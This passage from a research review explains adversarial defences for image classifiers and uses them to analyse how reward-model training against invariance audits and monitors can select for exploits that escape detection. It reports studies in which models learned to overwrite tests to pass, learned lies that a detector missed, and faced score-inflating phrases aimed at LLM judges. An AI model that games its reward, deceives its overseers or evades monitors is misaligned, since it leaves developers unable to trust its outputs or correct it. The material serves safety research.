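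Weili Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022, and its early results overstated its robustness. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 81.4% against BPDA with averaging, but 51.3% against an attack that followed gradients through the purifier more closely. A variant fell to 0% against DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes smooth changes across larger areas of the picture. These changes resemble ordinary image content, so the diffusion model leaves them in. DiffBreak limits how different the picture looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so its result is not directly comparable with the other two.

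Newer purifiers have resisted these attacks better. They adjust the picture repeatedly until it fits what the diffusion model has learned about natural images, rather than running a fixed restoration. At each adjustment, TARO compares restorations from several noise levels, since heavier noise removes more of the attacker's alteration but also more detail. One version also uses a model of what adversarial alterations look like. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy and includes AAOpt, an earlier purifier by the two researchers who developed TARO.

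| Purifier | BPDA with averaging | Gradients through the purifier | DiffBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.4% | 51.3% | 0.0% (variant) |
| AAOpt | 91.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| TARO with model of alterations | 92.5% | 86.9% | 90.1% |

These are some of the strongest results in favour of transforming the input, but they come from the defence's own inventors and may not hold against stronger attacks. The DiffBreak test used 64 pictures and 100 attack steps, and the attack through the purifier used 20 steps and approximate gradients. The tuned Barrage also looked strong until attackers ran more than a thousand steps with a better optimiser. A simpler version of TARO scored 88.3% against the approximate gradients but 71.1% against AutoAttack with gradients through the full process, although the version in the table still scored 87.5% against that AutoAttack test.

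Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers on a more practical task in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. An AI agent looked at a picture of a web shop and chose one of five products. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product, by up to 64/255 per colour value, to make the agent choose it. The changes were visible, but people could still recognise the products. On 60 pages, Lin and colleagues compared attackers who did not know about the defence with attackers who optimised through it.

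| Defence | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same purifier with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG compression lost most of its protective effect against an informed attacker, but the purifier with more noise lost little. That purifier also lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by about five percentage points, compared with three for the setting with less noise. Lin and colleagues treat the results for informed attackers as upper bounds on the purifiers' accuracy, since a better attack might lower it further. Their attack averaged over only two noise draws at each of 60 steps.

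In a separate test on photographs containing text, Lin and colleagues varied the range of JPEG quality settings that the attacker prepared for. The defence used a setting of 20. The agent kept 70.6% accuracy against attacks prepared for settings from 60 to 95. Accuracy fell to 58.5% after they added an attack prepared for settings from 10 to 95. A transformation outside the attacker's family therefore helped, but some of the benefit disappeared when the attacker widened the family to include it.

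Resistance does not always depend on randomness. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested networks that compress and rebuild a picture, always giving the same result for the same picture. Some of these networks fill in plausible details that compression has removed, such as the texture of leaves. Under attacks adapted to each defence, with a budget of 4/255, the two best of these kept 34.5% and 39.0% accuracy. Their less realistic versions kept 16.3% and 26.7%, and JPEG kept 5.2%. At twice the budget, the two best kept about 21%. Räber and colleagues argue that realistic reconstruction itself makes attacks harder. Their default attack took only ten steps, so a longer attack may lower these figures too.

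### Checks with different weaknesses

A defender could also choose at random among several purifiers. This helps only if the same altered picture rarely fools all of them. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered pictures to defeat one diffusion purifier and tried them on others, including filters and compression methods. With a budget of 4/255, the pictures succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The attacker had no access to the other purifiers, but all of them fed the same classifier. Purifiers that work in different ways can therefore fail against the same alterations.

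Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, tried to train these shared weaknesses away. They put four small filters in front of a classifier and trained them to preserve its answers on ordinary pictures while making their gradients disagree. They measure agreement between two gradients g₁ and g₂ by the square of the cosine of the angle between them:

Γ = (g₁·g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖))².

Γ is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Guesmi and Shafique derive a bound showing that low gradient agreement limits how well an attack computed on one filter transfers to another. They also report that the defence outperformed adversarial training and diffusion purification under adaptive attacks.

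The bound does not cover an attacker who averages over all four filters. If the gradients are equally long and perpendicular to one another, a small step along their average raises the error through each filter by half as much as a step of the same length aimed at that filter alone. With n such filters, the fraction is 1/√n. So even against four checks with unrelated gradients, the attacker could compensate by doubling the length of the alteration.

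Directly opposed gradients would stop it, as in the two-pixel example with weights of (1, −1), but the swap in that example also reversed the classifier's score for every ordinary picture. Guesmi and Shafique's measure squares the cosine, which removes its sign, so it would score opposed gradients as complete agreement.

### Randomised smoothing

One defence based on random noise comes with a proof. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard result in 2019, under the name randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and answers with the label that the classifier gives most often. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No alteration shorter than

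R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into the corresponding number of standard deviations. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. If every other copy gets the runner-up label, then p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof finds the worst possible classifier. Altering a picture by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d. This does the most damage when the boundary between the labels is a flat plane perpendicular to the move. If a share p_A of the copies has the winning label before the move, the plane lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the original picture. After the move, that share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half until d reaches R. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, for example, R is 0.64. An alteration of length 0.3 would lower the winning label's share from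 90% to 75% in the worst case, so the majority would stay the same.

An attacker cannot beat this guarantee with a better optimiser, but the radius can be small. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph contains 150,528 colour values. An alteration of length 0.64 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.4 steps on a 255-step scale, whereas many of the attacks allowed 8 steps. Attackers can succeed beyond the radius, and Gao and colleagues tested their attacks against this kind of random noise.

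The defender also has to estimate p_A from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993. Smaller samples give much weaker bounds. If an auditor draws ten rewordings at random and they all produce the same verdict, the auditor can be 95% confident only that at least 74% of the rewordings in the family would produce it, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The radius formula itself doesn't apply to rewordings, because it relies on normal noise and a numerical distance between inputs.

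Even a perfect estimate would guarantee only that the answer is stable. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture has p_A = 1 and an unlimited radius. The radius is also measured from the picture the classifier receives, so if an attacker has already altered a photograph enough to get a wrong label, the defender may certify that the wrong label is stable. The defender then learns only that the original photograph either gets the same label or lies outside the radius.

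### Verdicts that should have changed

A stable answer is useful only while the right answer stays the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small alterations that turn one handwritten digit into another without changing the classifier's answer. Excessive invariance causes such errors, as when an altered 3 looks like a 5 to people but the classifier still answers 3.

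To make these pictures automatically, they searched the training data for the picture of a different digit most similar to the original, allowing small rotations and shifts, then moved the original towards it as far as the perturbation budget allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. The labellers all gave the same answer for 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

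One classifier in the test had a mathematical proof, obtained by a method other than randomised smoothing, that at least 87% of its answers on the standard test digits were correct and would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels for the altered pictures only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the limit allowed changes large enough to alter what some of the pictures showed.

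Classifiers with more protection against ordinary adversarial examples tended to make more of these errors. In one test, the attack changed as few pixels as possible, typically about 25. On the pictures that people labeled differently after the attack, an undefended classifier agreed with the new label 80% of the time, while the defended ones agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of classifiers to resist increasingly large perturbations, agreement with people fell.

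They trace the problem to how the defences measure similarity. Pixel distance does not match human judgment, so two pictures equally far from an original may differ greatly in meaning. In one photograph of a goldfinch, replacing the bird with a pineapple changed the image by the same distance as adding noise too faint to see. A classifier that ignores all changes of that size will miss the pineapple, while one that responds to all of them will react to the noise.

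Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always matches human labels is as hard as labelling the pictures correctly. With such a measure, anyone could label a new picture of a digit by comparing it with one example of each digit and choosing the nearest. An auditor has a similar difficulty deciding whether two versions of a response deserve the same rating, because a perfect answer would require knowing what affects the rating each deserves.

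The handwritten digits also show that a classifier can be stable without recognising a digit's shape. In this dataset, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes to each pixel barely affect that number, so a classifier that relied on it would be robust and often correct. Similarly, a rater who scores answers by their length would be stable under rewordings of equal length.

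Training on more transformations can help with such errors. Tramèr and colleagues trained some classifiers on digits rotated and shifted slightly before adding the usual adversarial changes. These classifiers agreed with people more often on the altered digits, although those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended classifier. Their theoretical model suggests that the most useful transformations vary the misleading feature while preserving the true label. For the rater who scores by length, an auditor would need versions that differ in length but deserve the same score.

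## What training against an audit selects for

Suppose a developer trains a language model on the verdicts of a rater who scores answers by their length, and the developer withholds the reward whenever an invariance audit flags a response. The model can still earn reward by padding its answers, but no longer through tricks that depend on a particular wording. Each part of an EOT attack has a counterpart in this training, so the mathematics of the attack also describes which exploits the training favours.

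### Matching the parts

| Attack on a classifier | Training on human ratings |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Rater, or the reward model that predicts raters' verdicts |
| Ordinary picture | Honest response |
| Alteration to the picture | Exploit |
| Label the attacker wants | A rating higher than the response deserves |
| Transformation family | The audit's rewordings and reorderings |
| Instability detector | The audit's flag |
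| Attacker | The training process |
| Perturbation budget | The penalty for moving away from the starting model |

The last row is the loosest match, because RLHF sets no fixed limit on how much a response may change. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward instead, so that training tries to

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀).

Here y is a response, r(y) is its reward, π gives the trained model's probability of writing each response, and π₀ gives the starting model's. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's responses. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model writes more responses that the starting model would rarely write. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as a penalty on moving away from the starting model.

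This penalty discourages gibberish, but it doesn't distinguish honest responses from exploits. If the starting model writes a particular kind of response 2% of the time, switching to that kind entirely incurs a penalty of β × ln 50, or about 3.9β, whether the responses are excellent or only look excellent.

### What the audit measures

Let Q be the quality of a response on the raters' scale. When raters see version t of the response, their average rating is

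R_t = Q + e_t,

where e_t is their error about that version. Assume that enough raters judge each version for random noise to average out. The audit uses only transformations that leave Q unchanged, so the difference between two versions is R_s − R_t = e_s − e_t. Quality cancels, which is why the auditor doesn't need to know it.

The error in version t is e_t = ē + d_t, where ē is the average error over all the versions and d_t is the difference between version t's error and that average. The average error also cancels in the subtraction, so the variance of the ratings depends only on d_t. The auditor therefore can't detect an error that is the same in every version. The table gives four invented responses, each in four versions.

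| Response | Quality | Ratings of the four versions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Framing-dependent exploit | 5 | 9, 5, 5, 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Invariant exploit | 5 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Underrated | 9 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 |

The audit flags only the framing-dependent exploit. It can't distinguish the honest response from the underrated one, although one is two points better.

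The assumption that Q stays fixed can fail. A joke depends on its wording, and a good explanation often depends on the order of its steps. Rewording or reordering them may make them worse, and the auditor would then mistake the rater's correct change of verdict for an error. Training against such an audit would discourage jokes and carefully ordered explanations as well as exploits.

### The audit as a penalty on variance

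Now suppose the developer adds the audit to the reward. A natural way is to reward a high average rating and penalise variation between versions:

maximise E[R(t(y))] − λ · Var[R(t(y))], with t drawn from T.

The first term is the EOT objective, with a rating in place of the log probability of the target label. The attack in the 2018 version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* also subtracted a penalty, which made its alterations harder for people to see. The variance penalty similarly makes exploits harder for the auditor to detect, because the auditor looks for variation.

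Substituting R = Q + e turns the objective into

Q + ē − λ · Var(e).

A point of average error adds as much to the score as a point of quality, so training will raise whichever is easier to raise. With λ = 1, the honest response in the table scores 7, the framing-dependent exploit scores 3 and the invariant exploit scores 9. A larger λ lowers only the framing-dependent exploit's score.

Even some framing-dependent exploits survive the penalty. If a trick adds a points to one version in four, the average rating rises by a/4 and the variance by 3a²/16. With λ = 1, the trick still raises the penalized score if it adds less than 4/3 of a point. A model could accumulate many such gains, each too small for an auditor to tell from noise.

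### Why scores are enough

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a gradient through the rater. The model writes several responses to a prompt, each gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely and the others less likely. Over many prompts, whatever tends to raise the score becomes more common.

No one needs to intend this result, either. In the 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI argues that the "adversary" may be just the optimisation process that adjusts the model's weights, which can favour exploits even if the model itself isn't trying to find any.

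An experiment in *Steering RL Training* shows how a model can learn a rare exploit from scores alone. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems and rewarded it when its code passed a test function. They left a loophole that let the model's code replace the test function with its own. The prompt named the test function but didn't mention that the model could replace it. Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of responses. Within about 80 to 100 training steps, cheating responses outnumbered correct ones, and the trained model cheated on 79% of evaluation problems.

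This exploit was unusually easy to learn because replacing the tests raised a failing score to full marks. A phrase that adds half a point to a noisy human rating would produce a much weaker training signal.

### An invented example

A small calculation shows what happens when training combines ratings with an audit. Suppose the starting model gives three types of response: honest responses, exploits that depend on framing, and exploits that don't. Raters give honest responses a 7 and both kinds of exploit a 9. The audit flags most of the framing-dependent exploits and, by mistake, a few of the other responses. A flagged response earns 0.

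| Type | Starting share | Rating | Flagged | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 7 | 5% | 6.65 |
| Framing-dependent exploit | 18% | 9 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Invariant exploit | 2% | 9 | 5% | 8.55 |

If training fully optimises the reward minus the KL penalty, the new share of each type is proportional to

old share × exp(expected reward / β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every response. Solving for π(y) gives the rule. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

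With β = 1, honest responses keep their weight of 0.8 as the baseline. Invariant exploits earn 1.9 more than honest responses, so their weight is 0.02 × e^1.9 ≈ 0.134. Framing-dependent exploits earn 5.75 less than honest responses, so their weight is 0.18 × e^−5.75 ≈ 0.0006. Dividing each weight by the total of about 0.934 gives the shares in the table below. In the rows without an audit, the flag rates are those an auditor would find by running an audit after training.

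| Training | Honest | Framing-dependent | Invariant | All exploits | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 18% | 2% | 20% | 20.3% |
| β = 1, no audit | 35% | 58% | 6% | 65% | 55% |
| β = 1, with audit | 86% | 0.1% | 14% | 14% | 5.1% |
| β = 0.5, no audit | 7% | 84% | 9% | 93% | 76% |
| β = 0.5, with audit | 47% | 0.0% | 53% | 53% | 5.0% |

The audit cuts the share of exploits from 65% to 14% when β = 1, and from 93% to 53% when β = 0.5. But it also makes invariant exploits more common, because framing-dependent exploits no longer compete with them.

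However, the flag rate no longer shows how common exploits are. It is about 5% whether 14% or 53% of responses are exploits. With β at about 0.83, training would leave the share of exploits at its initial 20% while the flag rate fell from 20.3% to 5%. A developer who watched only the flag rate would think the problem had mostly gone away.

Passing the audit also becomes weaker evidence that a response is not an exploit. Before training, 20% of all responses are exploits, but only 4.6% of those that pass the audit are. After training with the audit at β = 1, 14.4% of all responses are exploits, as are 14.3% of those that pass.

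The kind of exploit the audit misses matters more than how many it misses. This audit catches 81.5% of the starting model's exploits. If it caught 81.5% of each kind, exploits would receive far less reward on average than honest responses, and training at β = 1 would reduce their share to about 0.2%. The 14% share comes from one kind of exploit that the audit almost never catches.

Developers sometimes train in rounds and measure each round's KL penalty from the model the previous round produced. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same optimum as one round with β lowered to β/k. Two rounds at β = 1 would therefore take the share of exploits in the example from 20% to 14% and then to 53%, so a developer who saw the share fall after the first round might wrongly expect it to fall again. In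 the paper's experiments, the two methods reached similar reward model scores, but training in rounds gave better true quality. The formula describes where training would end up, and a real run may stop earlier or take a better path.

The example also assumes that the types of response and their ratings stay fixed. In practice, the model could improve its honest answers or find new exploits, and raters could learn to recognise old ones.

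### Measurement, filter and reward term

The effect of an audit depends on how developers use its results. If they use it only to measure a model, training doesn't change. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) uses an "invariance audit" this way to test programs that score picture captions. It changes pictures and captions without changing how well they match, then checks whether the scores move. In the invented example, a held-out audit of the model trained without an audit would flag 55% of responses at β = 1, which is a strong warning, although the audit would still miss most of the invariant exploits.

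This separation is hard to maintain. FAR.AI points out that a tool used only for evaluation still influences training if its results decide whether developers stop a run or change its settings. Developers are unlikely to abandon an expensive model over one failed check. They will probably adjust the training and try again, and each attempt is another chance to produce a model that passes without being better.

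A developer can use an audit to filter whole models, discarding any that fail. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on an AI safety research forum, illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a developer who discards each failure and tries another method until a model passes has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one.

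If the developer instead penalises failure during training, the chance may stay at 10%. In the thought experiment, every misaligned model that fails is a small change of weights away from a misaligned one that passes, so training would probably make that change. The post concludes that a misalignment detector is useful for choosing between finished models but that training on one is "doomed".

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that this conclusion is too general. By Bayes' rule,

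odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a good one passes / chance that a bad one passes).

Training on the test usually pushes the last ratio towards 1, but it may also improve the odds before the test, sometimes by enough to make the overall result better.

The same reasoning applies to single responses, and the invented example supports the reply. If the developer trains without the audit at β = 1 and then discards every flagged response, about 26% of the remaining responses are exploits, compared with 14% when the audit is part of the reward. At β = 0.5, the figures are 73% and 53%. Training on the audit gives the developer better responses, but the developer can no longer measure how good they are.

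Ghafouri and colleagues propose filtering earlier, by removing flagged responses from the training data. This penalises flagged responses less than giving them a reward of 0. A simple training method might favour responses in proportion to how far they score above the current average. If flagged responses get 0, the average reward at the start of the example is 5.7. Framing-dependent exploits average 0.9, so training strongly discourages them. If the developer removes flagged responses instead, the average of the rest is 7.1, and the one framing-dependent exploit in ten that passes the audit still gets 9, so training slightly favours this type. Invariant exploits score well above average either way.

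*Steering RL Training* compared these two uses of a monitor that looked for cheating on programming problems. With a perfect monitor, a penalty reduced cheating to about 0%, while removing the flagged responses reduced it to 0.9%. The remaining cheating came from responses that solved the problem but also tried to replace the tests. The monitor didn't flag these responses, so training could still reward them, and the habit spread. When the monitor made mistakes, penalties still reduced cheating more than removal did, but they did more damage to the model's programming ability.

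The type of mistake mattered here too. With a penalty, a monitor whose answers the experimenters had flipped at random 10% of the time left an average of 15% cheating, all of it from one of three runs. A monitor based on the model's internal activations was right only 80% of the time but left no cheating. The experimenters suspect that it also detected early signs of cheating. They also saw some models learn to exploit flaws in a monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which studies the same model in three settings, also warns that training against a monitor could produce evasion, and says the field's understanding of how to use monitors in training is limited.

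### FAR.AI's case that training exploits its overseers

FAR.AI's 2023 essay covers any use of a "helper" system, such as the reward model in RLHF, to train or check a main system. It argues that all current machine-learning systems that do non-trivial tasks have weaknesses a moderately resourced attacker could exploit. If the helper's scores are the training signal, exploiting its weaknesses is one way to achieve the training objective. The main system will therefore tend to exploit the helper and may end up misaligned.

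The essay's strongest evidence that capable systems are still vulnerable comes from the board game Go. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games. FAR.AI had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit because they train by playing to win, which makes resisting opponents the main purpose of their design.

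FAR.AI rates the risk of several training methods, using what it describes as subjective ratings. It rates training on a learned reward model as high risk. It rates imitating human examples as low to medium risk because imitation gives the model little incentive to exploit anything. Auditing tools get the same rating because they normally supply no training signal and the main system can't learn to defeat them by trial and error. An invariance audit that affects the reward loses both protections.

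The essay also gives reasons for doubt. An overseer can learn during training, so people who notice an exploit can correct the reward model before the exploit spreads. This works only if they notice in time, and a model may learn to fool them as well. FAR.AI mentions a system that learned to appear to grasp an object without doing so. It also concedes that most research on adversarial examples has studied settings very different from those that matter for alignment. It adds that people may have adversarial examples too, but that these are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is a black box.

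Only part of this case carries over to human raters. An objective that includes their ratings rewards exploiting the raters, just as one that includes a reward model's scores rewards exploiting the model. But the essay's evidence of exploitable weaknesses comes mainly from machines, so the weaknesses of human raters need separate evidence.

### What has to be true for invariant exploits to spread

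Training spreads invariant exploits only if such exploits exist, training can find them, and they receive higher reward than honest responses. In the formula, each new share is a multiple of the old one, so a type of response whose share starts at zero stays at zero. If the invented example had no invariant exploits, training with the audit would make nearly every response honest at either setting. *From Approximation to Emergence* states the general rule that, as β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the starting model could already produce.

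The formula also assumes that training covers every possible response. A real run samples only some of them, so it may miss a very rare exploit, even one that the formula weights heavily at low β.

Invariant exploits have less of an advantage over honest responses when raters score the honest responses higher. If honest responses in the example earned a rating of 8.5 instead of 7, invariant exploits would make up 6% of responses at β = 0.5 instead of 53%. Exploits should therefore spread most on tasks where the model can't write a good honest answer, or where raters can't recognise one.

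Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, ran an experiment close to the invented example. They trained language models on about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and used a lie detector that reads a model's internal activations. Instead of human raters, they used a fixed rule that scored a truthful answer 1, a lie that the detector missed 2 and a lie that it caught −1. They then turned these scores into preferences between answers. By design, some lies could escape detection and score better than the truth, so the main question was whether the models would learn to tell them.

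The trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies during labelling, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. A model that couldn't predict which lies the detector would miss should have preferred the truth in both cases. If the detector catches a share p of lies, the average lie scores 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p, which is more than the 1 for a truthful answer only if p is below one third. Training must therefore have favoured the kinds of lie that the detector missed, and the trained models' lies nearly always escaped it.

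The training method also mattered. The models in those two runs wrote new answers during training and learned from the scores, so they could discover which lies scored well. Models trained only on the existing pairs of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

A stronger KL penalty (a higher β) also kept models honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, raising β brought lying close to zero, while at β below 0.05 about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At the lowest β, the model gave nearly the same evasive answer to every question, changing a few words to fit. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference.

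Many of the lies that escaped the detector still scored much higher for lying than truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether a model has adapted to the one used for labelling. The experiment started with a model that was already honest and used lies that contradicted facts stated in the prompt, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere. It supports the claim that training can select for whatever a check misses. But a lie detector examines the model, while an invariance audit examines the raters' verdicts, so the experiment can't show how many errors of human judgment an invariance audit would miss.

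## Evidence from automated judges and reward models

Automated judges and reward models are easier to experiment on than people. A researcher can use a model to score thirty wordings of the same response without the earlier wordings influencing the later scores, and can retrain the model if the scores disagree. Researchers can therefore test whether more consistent ratings lead to better responses.

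### How much reward models depend on wording

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran what amounts to an invariance audit on ten leading reward models. They started from RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses to a prompt. They altered the test items in 28 ways and checked whether the models still preferred the better responses. Some changes were mechanical, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitated ordinary variation, including machine paraphrases, typing errors, and translation into Spanish and back. They usually made the same change to both responses so that any loss of style would affect both equally.

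The reward models consistently became less accurate when their inputs were changed, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, while the wrong solution puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which showed that reward models were partly relying on the format. A language model trained against such a reward model could raise its score by boxing wrong answers, and an audit that varied the format would detect this.

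Some of the altered items may not have deserved the same verdict as the originals, since a typing error or a missing word can change the meaning. Good machine paraphrases are less likely to change it. For *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers told GPT-4.1 to rewrite responses using as few of the original words as possible. They checked 40 of the rewrites by hand and found that 39 preserved the meaning. The exception was a response to a question with only one correct answer, such as the name of a country.

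### Training a reward model to be consistent

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases. They used a set of responses with human ratings and had another language model paraphrase each response. In simplified form, training tried to

minimise (R(y) − s)² + α(R(y) − R(y′))².

Here y is the response, y′ is its paraphrase, s is the human score and R is the reward model's score. The first term penalises deviation from the human score, and the second penalises differences between the scores for the two wordings. They set α to 10. For comparison, they trained another model to predict the human score for both wordings by minimising (R(y) − s)² + (R(y′) − s)².

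If the reward model scores both wordings 2 points too high, the consistency objective gives a penalty of 4, all from the first term, and the comparison objective gives 8. If the model overrates only the paraphrase by 2 points, the penalties are 40 and 4, respectively. Consistency training therefore concentrates on errors that depend on wording. Neither objective corrects mistakes in the human score s.

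The table shows accuracy on RewardBench before and after the alterations.

| Type of item | Ordinary training, original | Ordinary training, altered | Consistency training, original | Consistency training, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

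Consistency training raised accuracy on altered items in three of the four categories but lowered it on original items in all four. On safety items, the gap between original and altered accuracy shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but the model became less accurate on both kinds of item. An auditor who looked only at the gap would count this as an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that safety did not benefit because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

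Training with paraphrases also helped against kinds of change that the training had not included. On ordinary chat items, the average loss of accuracy from these other changes fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. An audit that uses only one kind of rewording might therefore help against others too, at least until a language model has trained against it.

### Whether consistency improved the responses

Next, Wu and colleagues had a language model generate 64 answers to each prompt and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring one. They also fine-tuned the language model on the selected answers. A separate automated judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, preferred the responses obtained with the consistent reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

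Automated judges often favour longer responses, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens. Responses obtained with the consistent reward model won 58% and 57% of these comparisons when it chose among 64 answers, and 52% when they fine-tuned on its choices. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 pairs and has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so the 52% result is compatible with no difference.

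This is the best evidence in the audit's favour, because making the scores more consistent seems to have improved the responses. But Llama-3-70B-Instruct also wrote the paraphrases for the consistency training, and no person rated the final responses. If the judge and the reward model shared an error, it would appear as higher quality in the comparison.

The intervention also differed from an audit that flags responses, because Wu and colleagues corrected the reward model before using it. This is more like teaching raters to be consistent than penalising responses on which the raters disagree.

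Choosing among 64 answers is also a weak search for exploits. An exploit as rare as the test-replacing loophole was before training (0.09% of responses) would appear in only about 6% of batches of 64. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), true reward improved at first but eventually fell as the reward model chose among more answers. Wu and colleagues tested only batches of 64, so their results can't show whether consistency would delay or prevent that fall.

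### Swapping the order of two responses

Order-swapping is the most common invariance check in automated judging. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research found GPT models favoured the first response shown to them, whatever its quality. If swapping the responses changes the verdict, the check counts the result as a tie. Researchers still use this check with the newest judges. For example, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) used it with GPT-5.6 Sol to compare two training methods.

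A judge that always picks the first response would produce only ties under this rule. But swapping the order doesn't remove an exploit inside a response, because the exploit moves with the response.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested such exploits in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. They had a language model write deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translation and summarisation, and people checked that the answers were poor. They then altered each poor answer with one of 15 attacks, paired it with a good reference answer, and showed the judge the pair in both orders. They measured an attack's success as the share of verdicts, across both orders, in which the judge failed to choose the reference.

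On summaries of computer code, this share averaged 74.0% across three attacks and four judges. If the judge had failed in only one order for every pair, the share would have been 50%. The judge therefore failed in both orders in at least 48% of cases (2 × 0.74 − 1), where an order-swap check would not have flagged a disagreement. On summaries of ordinary text, the share averaged 69.6%, so the judge failed in both orders in at least 39% of cases. These figures include any mistakes the judges would have made without an attack.

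Li and colleagues also measured whether an attack raised an answer's score by more than it changed the answer's quality. They divided the change in the judge's ten-point score by 10, then subtracted the change in a separate measure of quality, such as similarity to a reference translation. In the terms used earlier, this estimates the change in the judge's error rather than in its whole rating. On translation, the strongest attack, which combined several fixed templates, increased the error in 94.55% of cases.

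One defence in these tests split the words of a response into different tokens, much as an image defence might resize a picture. On translation, it reduced the success rate of attacks from about 60% to 17%, but it preserved only 30% of the judges' normal scoring, by the researchers' measure. A second defence asked another language model to spot attacks. It lowered the success rate to 27% and accepted 67% of ordinary responses. Both defences would need testing against attackers who had prepared for them.

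### Phrases that work on many questions

Attackers can also look for one piece of text that raises scores on many responses, much as a universal perturbation changes the labels of many pictures. In 2024, Vyas Raina and colleagues built such a phrase one word at a time, each time adding the word that most increased a judge's average score over a set of training responses. The phrase raised the scores of new responses and also worked on judges not used in the search.

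Alazraki and colleagues later tested a phrase from this method on different conversations and judges, and found it much less effective. With the phrase added, one judge's average score for a model's responses rose from 7.29 to 7.41 out of 10, but three other judges' averages fell. Knowledgeable annotators identified 97% of the responses containing the phrase as manipulated. The phrase was at a disadvantage because the attackers had not optimised it for these judges or tasks. Still, a phrase that depends on particular words is easy to notice and would probably stop working if paraphrased.

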